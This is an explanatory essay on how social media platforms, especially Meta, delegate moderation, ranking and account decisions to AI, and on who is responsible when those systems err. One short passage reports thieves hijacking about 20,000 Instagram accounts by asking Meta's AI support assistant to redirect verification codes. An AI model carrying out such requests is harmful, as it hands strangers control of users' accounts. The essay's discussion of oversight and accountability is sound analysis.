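# Delegating Decisions to AI on Social Media: Reach, Responsibility and Human Control

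## How platforms hand decisions to machines

For every post, a social media platform must decide whether it breaks the rules, who sees it and how high it appears in their feeds, and occasionally whether its author may keep the account. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of items a day on its platforms Facebook and Instagram, and the company removes millions of posts and accounts a day, mostly automatically. Meta has thousands of reviewers, too few to look at every post.

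Delegating a decision means letting another person or a system make it for you, within limits you have set. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) treat all automation of decisions as delegation, in which a human who can answer for her actions hands a subordinate task to a machine that follows computational rules designed by a human. Ideally, she keeps control of the outcome. She sets the goals and limits, has a reasonable guarantee that the machine merely carries out her will, and understands how relying on it affects her own beliefs. They think this rarely happens in practice. On a platform, one obstacle is that a dozen teams each set a different part of the machine. Another is reach, meaning the number of people and posts that a single choice affects. A reviewer who misreads a rule gets some hundreds of posts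 wrong, while an engineer who builds the same misreading into software can get millions wrong within hours.

### Moderation, ranking and accounts

Moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules about content. Automated moderation uses software to find posts or accounts that break those rules and to remove, hide, label or demote them. The results are usually visible, since a post disappears or a warning screen covers it, and the author gets a message.

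Ranking is the ordering of posts in a user's feed by a computed score, and recommendation is the selection of posts or accounts that the user did not ask to follow. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, from the Oversight Board (a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions), describes this as the other large job, besides moderation, that platforms have automated. AI systems analyse what users do and rank posts to suit them. Ranking can affect people who have broken no rules, and an author whose post is placed at the bottom of every feed may never find out. The company makes its choice when its designers pick the factors that go into the score and the weight of each.

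Users also delegate decisions to a platform's algorithm. Loi and Spielkamp describe a woman who joins a social network because all her friends are on it. She relies on its algorithm to show her what matters, but the company has tuned the algorithm to maximise her screen time, so she misses evenings out that she would have found more rewarding. She accepts the company's goal because it comes with something she wants and has no good substitute for. Although she and the company both delegate to the algorithm, only the company can change its instructions.

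Account decisions cover bans, the recovery of lost or hijacked accounts, and customer support. In March 2026 Meta (2026) began a global rollout of an AI support assistant that resets passwords, changes profile settings, takes reports of scams and explains why a post was removed, typically within five seconds. It also began using the assistant to help people who cannot log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta said people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts.

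One reason not to hand account bans to machines is that a ban takes away far more than the removal of a single post. Small business owners can lose their livelihood, and other users their contacts and their whole library of photos, according to the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta disabled permanently in 2025. In its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026), the Board agreed with the ban because the account had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist, but it raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts generally. More than 750 members of the public sent comments. Many believed that no human had looked at their case even on appeal, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning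 accounts are baffling*. They may have been wrong, but they had no way to check, which is presumably why the Board wants companies to be open about the part automation plays in account reviews.

### From reviewers to classifiers to language models

For years human reviewers made most moderation decisions, and at Meta they spent the vast majority of their time on posts that other users had reported. Software had narrower jobs, such as filtering spam, recognising copies of known files and blocking listed words. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) places word blocking first among five methods, and many platforms still use it for some sensitive terms. Around 2016, according to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), platforms brought in machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort posts into categories. In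 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content his company (now called Meta) removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. The digital-rights group EFF dates the turning point to 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced the review workforce and platforms expanded their use of automation, which they then kept. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, came next. In January 2025 Meta said it had started using them for a second opinion before some removals. In August 2025 TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI, and in March 2026 Meta set out a plan to shift enforcement to more advanced AI over several years.

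### One post, step by step

In this invented example, a local reporter receives a message threatening to burn her house down. She posts a screenshot of it on a social media platform with the caption "This is what I woke up to." The platform's policy team has written a rule against threats of violence, with an exception for people who share a threat to report or condemn it, so her post breaks no rule. The platform and the scores below are also invented, but real companies use each of the steps.

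The software first turns the picture into a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and checks it against the hashes of files that somebody has already judged to break a rule. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces the method through YouTube's Content ID for copyright (2007); PhotoDNA for child sexual abuse material, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009; and a database of terrorist content that several companies announced in 2016. At this step the software applies the judgement of whoever put the original file on the list. When companies share a list, one such judgement can take effect on several platforms.

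Engineers also choose how close a copy has to be to count as a match. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with three images. The first carries a false claim about public health, the second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the third looks almost the same but has two words changed, which makes the headline true. A loose match takes down the true headline, while a tight one lets the screenshot through. The company also decides what happens after a match. According to TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the professional association for trust and safety staff, the system either acts on the post automatically or sends it to a reviewer for confirmation.

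The reporter's screenshot is new and matches nothing, so it goes to a classifier, which gives the post a score of 0.88 out of 1 for how likely it is to be a violent threat. At Meta, artificial intelligence teams build general models that can recognise what is in a photo or process text, and "integrity teams" build on these to predict specific things such as hate speech or graphic violence. Each decision a reviewer makes becomes a training example. If past reviewers mostly saw the words "burn your house down" in real threats, the classifier will have learned that association, and the caption will have little effect on the score.

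The next step is a language model, which receives the post together with the policy text and judges whether the post complies. The policy team's wording therefore affects decisions far more directly than it does with a classifier, which learns a policy only through examples. Bernard reports that Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive, argues for this approach. Willner and his former colleague Samidh Chakrabarti trained a small model called COPE on many different policies and the outcomes each one leads to. He says that a team can test a change of wording instantly, whereas older methods needed months to retrain classifiers or outsourced moderators. The people who train the model and those who decide which posts it judges also influence the result. Meta also uses language models to clear posts, removing them from the queue for human review when it is sure they break no rule, according to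 EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

In the example, the model fails to apply the exception because the caption never states that the reporter condemns the threat. The policy team did not think to add that a victim who posts a screenshot of a threat usually condemns it, even without saying so. The platform's software combines the two results into a confidence of 0.96.

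The post's score is a prediction, and a separate system turns it into an action. Meta calls this its enforcement technology, which can delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team, among other options. The decisive setting is the threshold, the score above which the system acts without human review. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers with two thresholds. Posts that score above the lower one go to a reviewer, and the system removes a post automatically only at a very high level of confidence. Managers of the invented platform have set these thresholds at 0.60 and 0.95. The system removes the post without any employee having seen it.

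At 0.90, the post would have joined a queue for human review. Meta orders this queue by severity, by how fast a post is spreading and by how likely it is to break a rule, so the people who design the ordering largely determine which doubtful posts a reviewer sees in time. A complaint from another user doesn't guarantee human review either, because Meta settles the report automatically when its technology can analyse the post.

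The reporter then gets a notice based on a template that policy and legal staff wrote and product designers shortened. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on the duties of online platforms, requires a statement of reasons for a removal, including whether the platform used automated means. The DSA requires human involvement when a user appeals, but not before a post is removed. Users have six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must handle complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not by automated means alone. If a reviewer reads the caption, understands its point and restores the post, the correction becomes a training example, and the next similar screenshot may score a little lower.

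A real post can go through several rounds of automated and human review. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be "hanged" for their part in a political crisis. A news outlet posted the video on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times, and two human reviewers disagreed about whether it violated the rules. Policy specialists then decided to leave it up, and Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which agreed that it should stay up.

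### Where to set the threshold

Of all these choices the threshold is the easiest to put into numbers. The following figures are invented and describe no real platform.

If users post one billion items in a day and 0.5% of them break a rule, there are 5 million violations and 995 million innocent posts. A system that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent posts would remove 4.5 million posts rightly and 4.975 million wrongly. More than half of its removals would be mistakes, even though it errs on only one innocent post in 200, because innocent posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1.

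Now suppose someone raises the threshold, so that the same model acts only on higher scores. It then catches only 70% of violations, but wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-violating content.

| Posts per day (invented figures) | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 4.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Violations missed | 0.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Innocent posts removed | 4.975 million | 0.995 million |
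| Share of removals that were right | 47% | 78% |

The change spares almost 4 million innocent posts a day and leaves another million violations online. Wrongful removals (false positives) hurt the people who posted, while missed violations (false negatives) hurt the people those posts threaten, cheat or disgust. Setting the threshold means choosing which group bears the errors, a human choice that engineering skill cannot settle. A million more missed violations may be acceptable for spam but probably not for credible death threats, and a platform can set different thresholds for different rules. A better model could reduce both kinds of error at once, but someone would still have to choose its threshold.

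Meta describes the same dilemma, in which technology that is too aggressive will remove millions of posts that break no rule, and technology that is not aggressive enough will miss altered copies of posts that do. The head of a company can make this choice. Kayyali quotes Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". This moves two of the largest platforms in the world from the left column to the right. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that EFF recommends, allow automated removal only where there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process, but they don't specify how high is sufficient.

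The example also shows why a single percentage can mislead. Kayyali warns that a company may call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several things. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that were correct, recall is the share of violations the system caught, and precision is the share of flagged posts that were violations. With the lower threshold, the invented system has a recall of 90%, a precision of 47% and an accuracy of 99.45%. A system that never removed anything would be more accurate, at 99.5%, because it would be right about every innocent post.

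Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the average precision of enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, well above both columns of the table. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in one quarter of 2025. The higher threshold in the example would also stay below 0.1%, yet it takes down nearly a million innocent posts a day. For every hundred billion items, 0.1% would mean a hundred million wrongful removals. The true number may be far lower, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much lower. Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out that wrongful removals also increase if the company acts on more content at the same precision.

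### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When the reporter asks who took down her post, she could mean three different things, and everyday speech runs them together.

Responsibility for the removal lies with the people whose actions and choices caused it, and who therefore deserve blame or praise. Here they are the policy writer who left a gap in the exception, the reviewers whose decisions trained the classifier, and the manager who set the threshold at 0.95. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Loi and Spielkamp break it into responsibility, answerability and sanctionability. Answerability requires that one party be able and willing to reveal the reasons and that the other have a right to ask for them. Sanctions can include moral blame or loss of customers as well as legal punishment. Liability is narrower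 than either responsibility or accountability. It is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise make it good.

The three often fall to different people. The manager who chose the threshold bears some responsibility, but the reporter cannot question her. The employee who handles the appeal must explain something he had no part in. Loi and Spielkamp find the same mismatch in public hiring, where a candidate the software ranked low may be entitled to an answer from the personnel office, but not from the boss who pushed the office to use the software. They would say such a candidate gets answerability in form only.

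Liability does not always accompany the other two. Suppose the platform leaves up a real threat against the reporter. In the United States, Section 230, a statute that shields platforms from most liability for content posted by others, may well mean that the company pays nothing. Its managers could still be to blame for setting a careless threshold, and a newspaper or a legislative committee could still demand that they explain it. Conversely, some legal rules make a firm pay for harm even when nobody in it did anything blameworthy.

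### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Companies and regulators often promise that a human will stay involved. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Union distinguished three ways to keep a human involved, and the human's task is very different in each.

A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. In the strict version, a person decides each case and the machine only advises. The reviewer who reads the reporter's appeal is in the loop for that one appeal. People could not fill this role for every post. At thirty seconds each, a billion posts would take about a million reviewers a full eight-hour day. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in to change or stop it. On the invented platform, this might be an analyst who notices that people who report threats against themselves are winning most of their appeals. A human in command decides whether, when and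 how the company uses the system, considering its legal and social effects, and can override it. An executive who ruled that software may flag threats but never remove them would be in command.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises three kinds of human oversight. People are in the loop on appeals against disabled accounts, where they make the final decision. Teams are on the loop, tracking every model's accuracy after its release and looking for unexpected changes. People in command decide when to move to "AI-first enforcement", which Meta says it will do only where the technology has consistently done better than its existing systems in all of its tests.

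People who review individual decisions catch different mistakes from people who monitor the totals. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives on Meta's platforms for what the company called a very brief period. A reviewer handling appeals one at a time would have seen a run of odd removals and could have reversed each one, but it took someone watching the totals to see that they had a common cause and to stop it.

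## The case for letting machines apply the rules

Platforms and engineers begin their case for automated moderation with volume. Luu's *diseconomies scale* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that when he started Facebook in his dorm room, he could not have had 10,000 or 40,000 people moderating content, and AI that could look for harmful posts did not exist. Meta now has both the money and the software to search for them.

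Speed matters as much as volume. By the time a user reports a scam ad, it has already reached someone who might have fallen for it. In 2025 Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes the ads Meta never found. Software can also combine clues that mean little separately. In one of Meta's tests, someone logged into an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer might have thought each action harmless, but the AI recognised the combination as a takeover and prevented it.

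Luu rejects Zuckerberg's argument, noting that he made it in the same year that Meta's internal documents indicated the company was exposing 100,000 minors a day to sexual abuse imagery. Meta also gave automation an early trial during the pandemic, when outsourced moderators could not view such material at home. Australia's online safety regulator saw a 600% increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during that period, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Meta told the regulator that AI was still very imperfect and that humans had to stay involved. Lockdowns also changed how people used the internet, so the use of AI can't explain the whole increase. Defenders of delegation can also answer that the software of 2020, unlike a language model, could not read a written policy.

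### One reading of the rule

Thousands of reviewers will read the same rule in slightly different ways. The two who disagreed about the Pakistani politician's speech were applying the same rules. Differences in how reviewers work can also affect Meta's statistics. The company uses labelled samples to estimate how common violating content is, and its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, so the amount of nudity users posted may not have changed.

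A single model can apply the same reading of the rules to everyone, so two people who post the same joke get the same result. Engineers can test it on last month's posts before releasing it, and they can correct any misreading they find everywhere at once, without spending months retraining reviewers. Meta argues on these grounds that AI helps the company apply human judgement more consistently and doesn't replace it.

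However, applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is interpreted correctly. If a thousand people post screenshots of threats they have received, inconsistent reviewers will leave many of them up, while a model that misses the exception for recipients of threats may remove them all. An engineer could reply that one mistake repeated a thousand times is easier to notice and fix than a thousand unrelated ones, provided that somebody monitors the totals.

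### Languages and graphic material

A platform that relies on human reviewers needs them for every language its users write in. Meta says it previously covered around 80 languages and that its more advanced systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It also says it can add capacity in any language when needed, and that the systems adapt to regional slang, code words and the meanings of emoji. This could matter a great deal if a conflict breaks out where the company has few reviewers.

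The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the possible benefits of Meta's plan include fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in low-resource languages. But these languages are harder for a model to learn because there is little text to learn from, so a model could cover one without judging its content well.

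Automation could also spare people from seeing the worst material. Former moderators have sued Facebook, claiming the work gave them post-traumatic stress disorder. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) recounts that Meta outsourced moderation to Kenya, where critics called its longtime contractor Sama a "sweatshop" for its treatment of poorly paid staff. Cognizant, another contractor, left the moderation business, and Sama later did too. Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* concluded that no one had a good answer to the workers' suffering. Meta now proposes to have machines do the repetitive review of graphic content, and it is hard to think of another proposal that would expose fewer people to it.

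The benefit is real, but some of the harm has already happened, because people had to look at disturbing material to produce the decisions from which the models learn. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) observes that many of those who helped train the systems, and were often harmed by doing so, now look set to lose their jobs. Moderators replaced by a machine no longer have to see the images, but they also lose their wages. The argument would be more convincing if companies offered these workers other jobs or continued to pay for their treatment.

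### People write the rules

On this view, people still make the rules when machines apply them. Meta says its experts will keep writing its policies and will design, train and evaluate the AI systems. They will also make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as deciding appeals over disabled accounts and whether to report someone to law enforcement. Meta's rules, which it calls the Community Standards, stay the same.

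Meta therefore remains answerable for decisions it delegates to a model. If the model removes the reporter's screenshot, Meta is responsible because it wrote the exception that the model missed, tested the model and chose to release it. In some respects the company would be easier to question than before, because a test can show how a model treats ten thousand posts, while a reviewer may not remember why she removed a particular post.

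All this depends on how good the tests are. A company that doesn't know where its model fails can apologise for a failure, but it cannot justify having trusted the model.

### Meta's programme in 2026

Meta had been moving this way for some time. In January 2025 it narrowed what its software looks for. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reported that the automated systems would concentrate on high-severity violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and that the company would review lesser ones only when users reported them. WYSU (2025) reported that by May 2025 Meta was relying more on AI to enforce its rules, as part of a push for speed that also brought AI into its reviews of the risks of new products.

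When the company set out its plan for more advanced AI on 19 March 2026, it published results from early tests:

- The AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation that broke the rules as review teams did, while the rate of mistakes fell by more than 60%.
- It found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day, aimed at login details, that no existing review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
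- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% after a broader test.

The first result is impressive if it holds up as it appears to, because moving a threshold would not normally improve both figures at once. The other results are mostly about fraud, and it is often easier to tell whether an account or a website is genuine than whether a post is satire.

Meta also said it would rely less on outside vendors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). TikTok had announced seven months earlier that it was replacing moderators with AI.

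In late June the Financial Times reported, citing four unnamed people, that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. The share might pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures measure review requests, not staff, so the title of Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) overstates the change.

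Accounts of the newspaper's report differ on when Meta replaced the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), in Chinese, and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, in Ukrainian, both say "this year", meaning 2026. The later date also fits Meta's announcement in March, when the company still described itself as experimenting with these systems, and is almost certainly right.

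Half of the review requests amounts to much less than half of all moderation decisions, because software already made most of those decisions. But the requests include many of the doubtful cases that the older systems had left to people.

The Financial Times also reported that Meta, which had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and support, told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Such a switch is far-reaching, as if the company had replaced thousands of reviewers at once with newcomers who had read the same rulebook and the same old cases.

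The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the motive and said it wanted better enforcement. Outside contractors lost work first, because Meta did not renew their contracts. In the spring it had also announced that it would lay off around 10% of its own workforce and move thousands of employees to new AI departments, though neither step was confined to moderation. In March it had said that it planned to strengthen its team of people with deep expertise in its standards. Both motives may well be genuine, but the expected savings give Meta a reason to judge its machines good enough.

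Meta launched an AI support assistant in March. Thieves got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking it to send verification codes to a different email address, which took no technical skill. Meta said it had fixed the flaw. Human help desk employees can fall for the same request, but a thief has to fool each one separately.

### What Meta has not published about its tests

Meta told the Financial Times that, in preliminary tests since March, language models made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and found 10% more actual violations. The company has not described how it ran these tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and there has been no independent check, as Infobae points out.

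These gaps make the figures hard to interpret. Meta says it compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If the reviewers' decisions are treated as correct, a "mistake" is a disagreement with them, and the test cannot reveal a misreading that they share with the AI. In the sexual solicitation test, the AI may have caught twice as much because it judged posts better or because it looked at more of them. Either would be useful, but only better judgement would show that the AI interprets a rule better than a person does.

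The 13% is also an average. As an invented example, suppose that reviewers make 5 mistakes in every 100 decisions in every language, while a model makes fewer in the major languages but more in the rest.

| Language of the post | Share of decisions | Reviewers' mistakes per 100 | Model's mistakes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major languages | 90% | 5 | 4 |
| Other languages | 10% | 5 | 7.5 |
| All languages | 100% | 5 | 4.35 |

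The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller languages. Meta has promised to wait until the technology does better in all of its tests. That would rule out this outcome if Meta tests the smaller languages separately, but it hasn't said whether it does.

The number of mistakes also depends on how many posts the company checks. Reviewers who judge a million posts and get 5% wrong make 50,000 mistakes, while a model that gets 4.35% wrong makes 87,000 if it judges two million.

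Meta also has not said which model achieved the result, which matters now that the company has switched to Muse Spark. It has also begun using AI to help measure how common violating content is, and its next reports will reflect this. If the measurement system misses the same violating posts as the enforcement system, the statistics will leave them out too.

Aswad and colleagues urged Meta in March to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also asked for regular audits of actual performance and for companies to be clear about how they align language models with human rights standards.

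### The employees' account

Some people who work with these systems at Meta think the change has gone too fast. In June one insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or shadow-banned them (hid them without telling the author), and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight. Critics inside the company also complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

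In accounts the Guardian published on 25 November 2026, several employees said anonymously that the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. Because AI acts much faster than a person, each failure reached more users. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their size, leaving what the employees called "skeleton teams". One employee repeatedly tried to contact colleagues about a problem, then found that their teams no longer existed. Another said that getting help with a highly nuanced case had become much harder, even for users who knew someone at Meta.

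Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that claims it enforces them based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless. It said that people can appeal and that its "latest tests" showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, the same figures it had given in June.

The employees and the company could both be right. Staff hear about the cases that go wrong, which cannot show how often the systems get things right, and they may also be worried about their own jobs. But Meta answered their complaints about nuance and smaller languages with an average, which is least informative in those areas. If the employees are wrong, Meta could show it by publishing its error rates for each language and each rule.

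Outside counts don't settle the dispute. Repro Uncensored, which tracks digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that these are only the incidents one group could document, and that they don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. Across all the platforms it tracked in those six months, the group knew of 296 cases in which users had appealed. It could document a response in only 98, and it is not known whether a person wrote any of those responses.

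## The claim that delegation leaves no one responsible

Defenders of delegation hold that the people who write the rules remain answerable when a machine applies them. But some philosophers argue that a machine that learns can do harm for which no one deserves blame, because nobody knew or controlled what it would do. They call this a responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from a condition most people would accept. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning she could freely choose between real alternatives.

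Under this condition, someone is usually responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a working candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

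Matthias's next premise is that learning machines break this arrangement. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find the one that caused an error. The designers of a neural network train it on examples, and it stores what it learns as numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. They can only test how it behaves. Some machines also keep learning after their release, so their surroundings shape them too. Matthias imagines a lift that has learned to reduce average waiting times. In a way its manufacturer could not have predicted, it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

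Matthias considers two ways to keep people responsible and rejects both. Human experts could check every decision, but if there were enough experts for that, nobody would need the machine. Society could stop using such machines, but he thinks most people would refuse, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concludes that for a growing number of harms, no person has enough knowledge or control to deserve blame.

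Matthias's argument only partly fits moderation. On the invented platform from the first section, engineers retrain the model only between releases, so they can test the exact version that will judge users' posts. They cannot predict what it will do with each post, but they can measure how often it goes wrong. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out an error. For a platform, this is the weakest step in his argument, because knowing how often errors will happen can be enough to make someone responsible for them. A caterer who knows that one meal in a thousand will make somebody ill is not excused by not knowing which one.

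Matthias's example closest to moderation is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. He thinks the programmer did the best he could and deserves no blame for the false alarms, provided people know the machine's limits beforehand. An engineer who sets a moderation threshold makes a similar trade-off. But the patient who risks a false alarm is also protected against a missed tumour, while someone whose post is wrongly removed suffers mostly for the protection of others.

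### Many hands and the nearest worker

Before Matthias, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, none of which requires a machine that learns. One is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that no single person seems to have caused its failure. Another is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, so that nobody has to explain them. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for the harm it does. The bug that more than doubled Meta's false positives late in 2025 shows why the second barrier matters. The bug explains the errors, but somebody wrote it and somebody else failed to catch it.

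Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the problem is older than machine learning, since bureaucracies and companies can also spread a decision so widely that everyone has an excuse. They think the single term "responsibility gap" hides four different problems:

- A culpability gap, the one Matthias described, means that nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm.
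- A moral accountability gap means that people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient how the software reached her diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap means that citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for example because programmers and private contractors now make choices that officials used to make.
- An active responsibility gap means that the people who design, manage or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

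They illustrate the last with an IT manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that dealing with its effects on people's well-being, privacy or political freedom is not her job. They see a remarkable example of this attitude in the developers of social networks who appear in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

Closing one gap can leave another open. If the platform fired an engineer over the removal of the reporter's screenshot, someone would have taken the blame, but the reporter still wouldn't know why her post was removed.

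The wrong person may also be blamed. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the worker nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who chose it.

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes working conditions that could easily produce this result. Managers introduce software that recommends decisions, usually without giving a say to the employees who must use it. Those employees have to work faster and assess recommendations they may only partly understand, yet they often keep final responsibility. In the example, such an employee might handle the reporter's appeal. If she has thirty seconds, sees a score of 0.96 and upholds the removal, she has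 made the only human decision on that post. In their hiring example, Loi and Spielkamp argue that blaming or punishing the poorly trained officer for an unfair result would not achieve accountability.

### What five people knew about one post

The reporter's screenshot was lawful and broke no rule, but the platform's software removed it because a language model failed to apply the exception for people who report a threat. Suppose the platform uses another company's model, as Meta did before it switched to its own, and an engineer proposed the 0.95 threshold and her managers approved it.

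| Person | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy author | The rule and its exception, but not how the model would read a caption that doesn't explicitly condemn the threat | The wording of the rule |
| Labellers | The posts in front of them, but not what the classifier would infer from their decisions | One label at a time |
| Model's supplier | The model's general weaknesses, but little about the platform's users | The model's training and what customers learned about its limits |
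| Engineer | How often the system was wrong at each score, but not on which posts | The proposed threshold |
| Executive | That software would remove posts no employee had seen, and whatever she had asked about its errors | Whether to use the system, and how many reviewers to employ |

None of the five knew that this post would come down, but several knew, or could easily have found out, that posts like it would. If the platform's scores are reliable, one in 25 posts with a score of 0.96 breaks no rule, and the engineer could work this out from her own test results.

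The labellers have the best excuse, because they may have labelled every post correctly and no single label would have changed the outcome. The policy author's ignorance excuses her less, because she could have spent an afternoon before the release testing her wording on a few hundred old screenshots. The supplier's share of the responsibility depends on whether it told the platform about weaknesses it had found.

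The engineer knew the error rate but could not hire more reviewers, while the executive who could hire them may never have seen it. Together they had the knowledge and control that Matthias requires, but neither had enough of both. This kind of gap comes from poor management and can occur even with a completely predictable machine. It can also suit the executive, who can later say that nobody told her. But choosing not to ask is an act, and people can fairly blame her for it.

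The number of people affected also matters. Adensamer and Klausner distinguish "retail bias", which comes from individual human decisions, from "wholesale bias", which comes from applying the same automated decision to many people. If care should increase with the number of people affected, the executive had to be more careful than anyone else on the list.

### Plenty of people who owe an answer

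Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm from AI usually leaves too many people responsible. He separates answering for a harm from being to blame for it. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part. Kiener's rule is that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she fulfilled that duty.

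Contributing to the harm is enough to create a duty to answer for it, even when others contributed too, although a larger contribution may make the duty more pressing. All five people in the example could owe the reporter an answer, if each had a duty to guard against wrongful removals. Kiener admits that his case is not conclusive, and most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. But his account explains why "nobody could have known" is an unsatisfying reply even when it is true.

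Kiener's view has two practical weaknesses on a platform. First, the reporter doesn't know who these five people are, so their duty to answer is of little use to her unless the company makes somebody speak for them. Second, Kiener allows a blameless person to give a short answer, such as "I did my best, but it was beyond my control". A driver might have to say this once in his life, but a platform with the higher threshold in the first section's example would have to say it almost a million times a day. The platform could hardly blame bad luck, since it chose the threshold knowing roughly how many wrongful removals would follow.

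### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He disagrees both with pessimists, who want to restrict AI or stop using it, and with optimists, who want to bridge the gap. The example supports him to some extent, because given what each person knew and could have done, much of their conduct is questionable and some of it is blameworthy. The machine's unpredictability is less of an excuse than it first seemed.

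Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position is incoherent. He argues that anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" cannot be indifferent to a responsibility gap, just as a calamity that bothers nobody makes no sense. This shows at most that the term implies something bad. Someone sympathetic to Königs would still want to know what would go wrong if nobody were to blame for the reporter's lost post.

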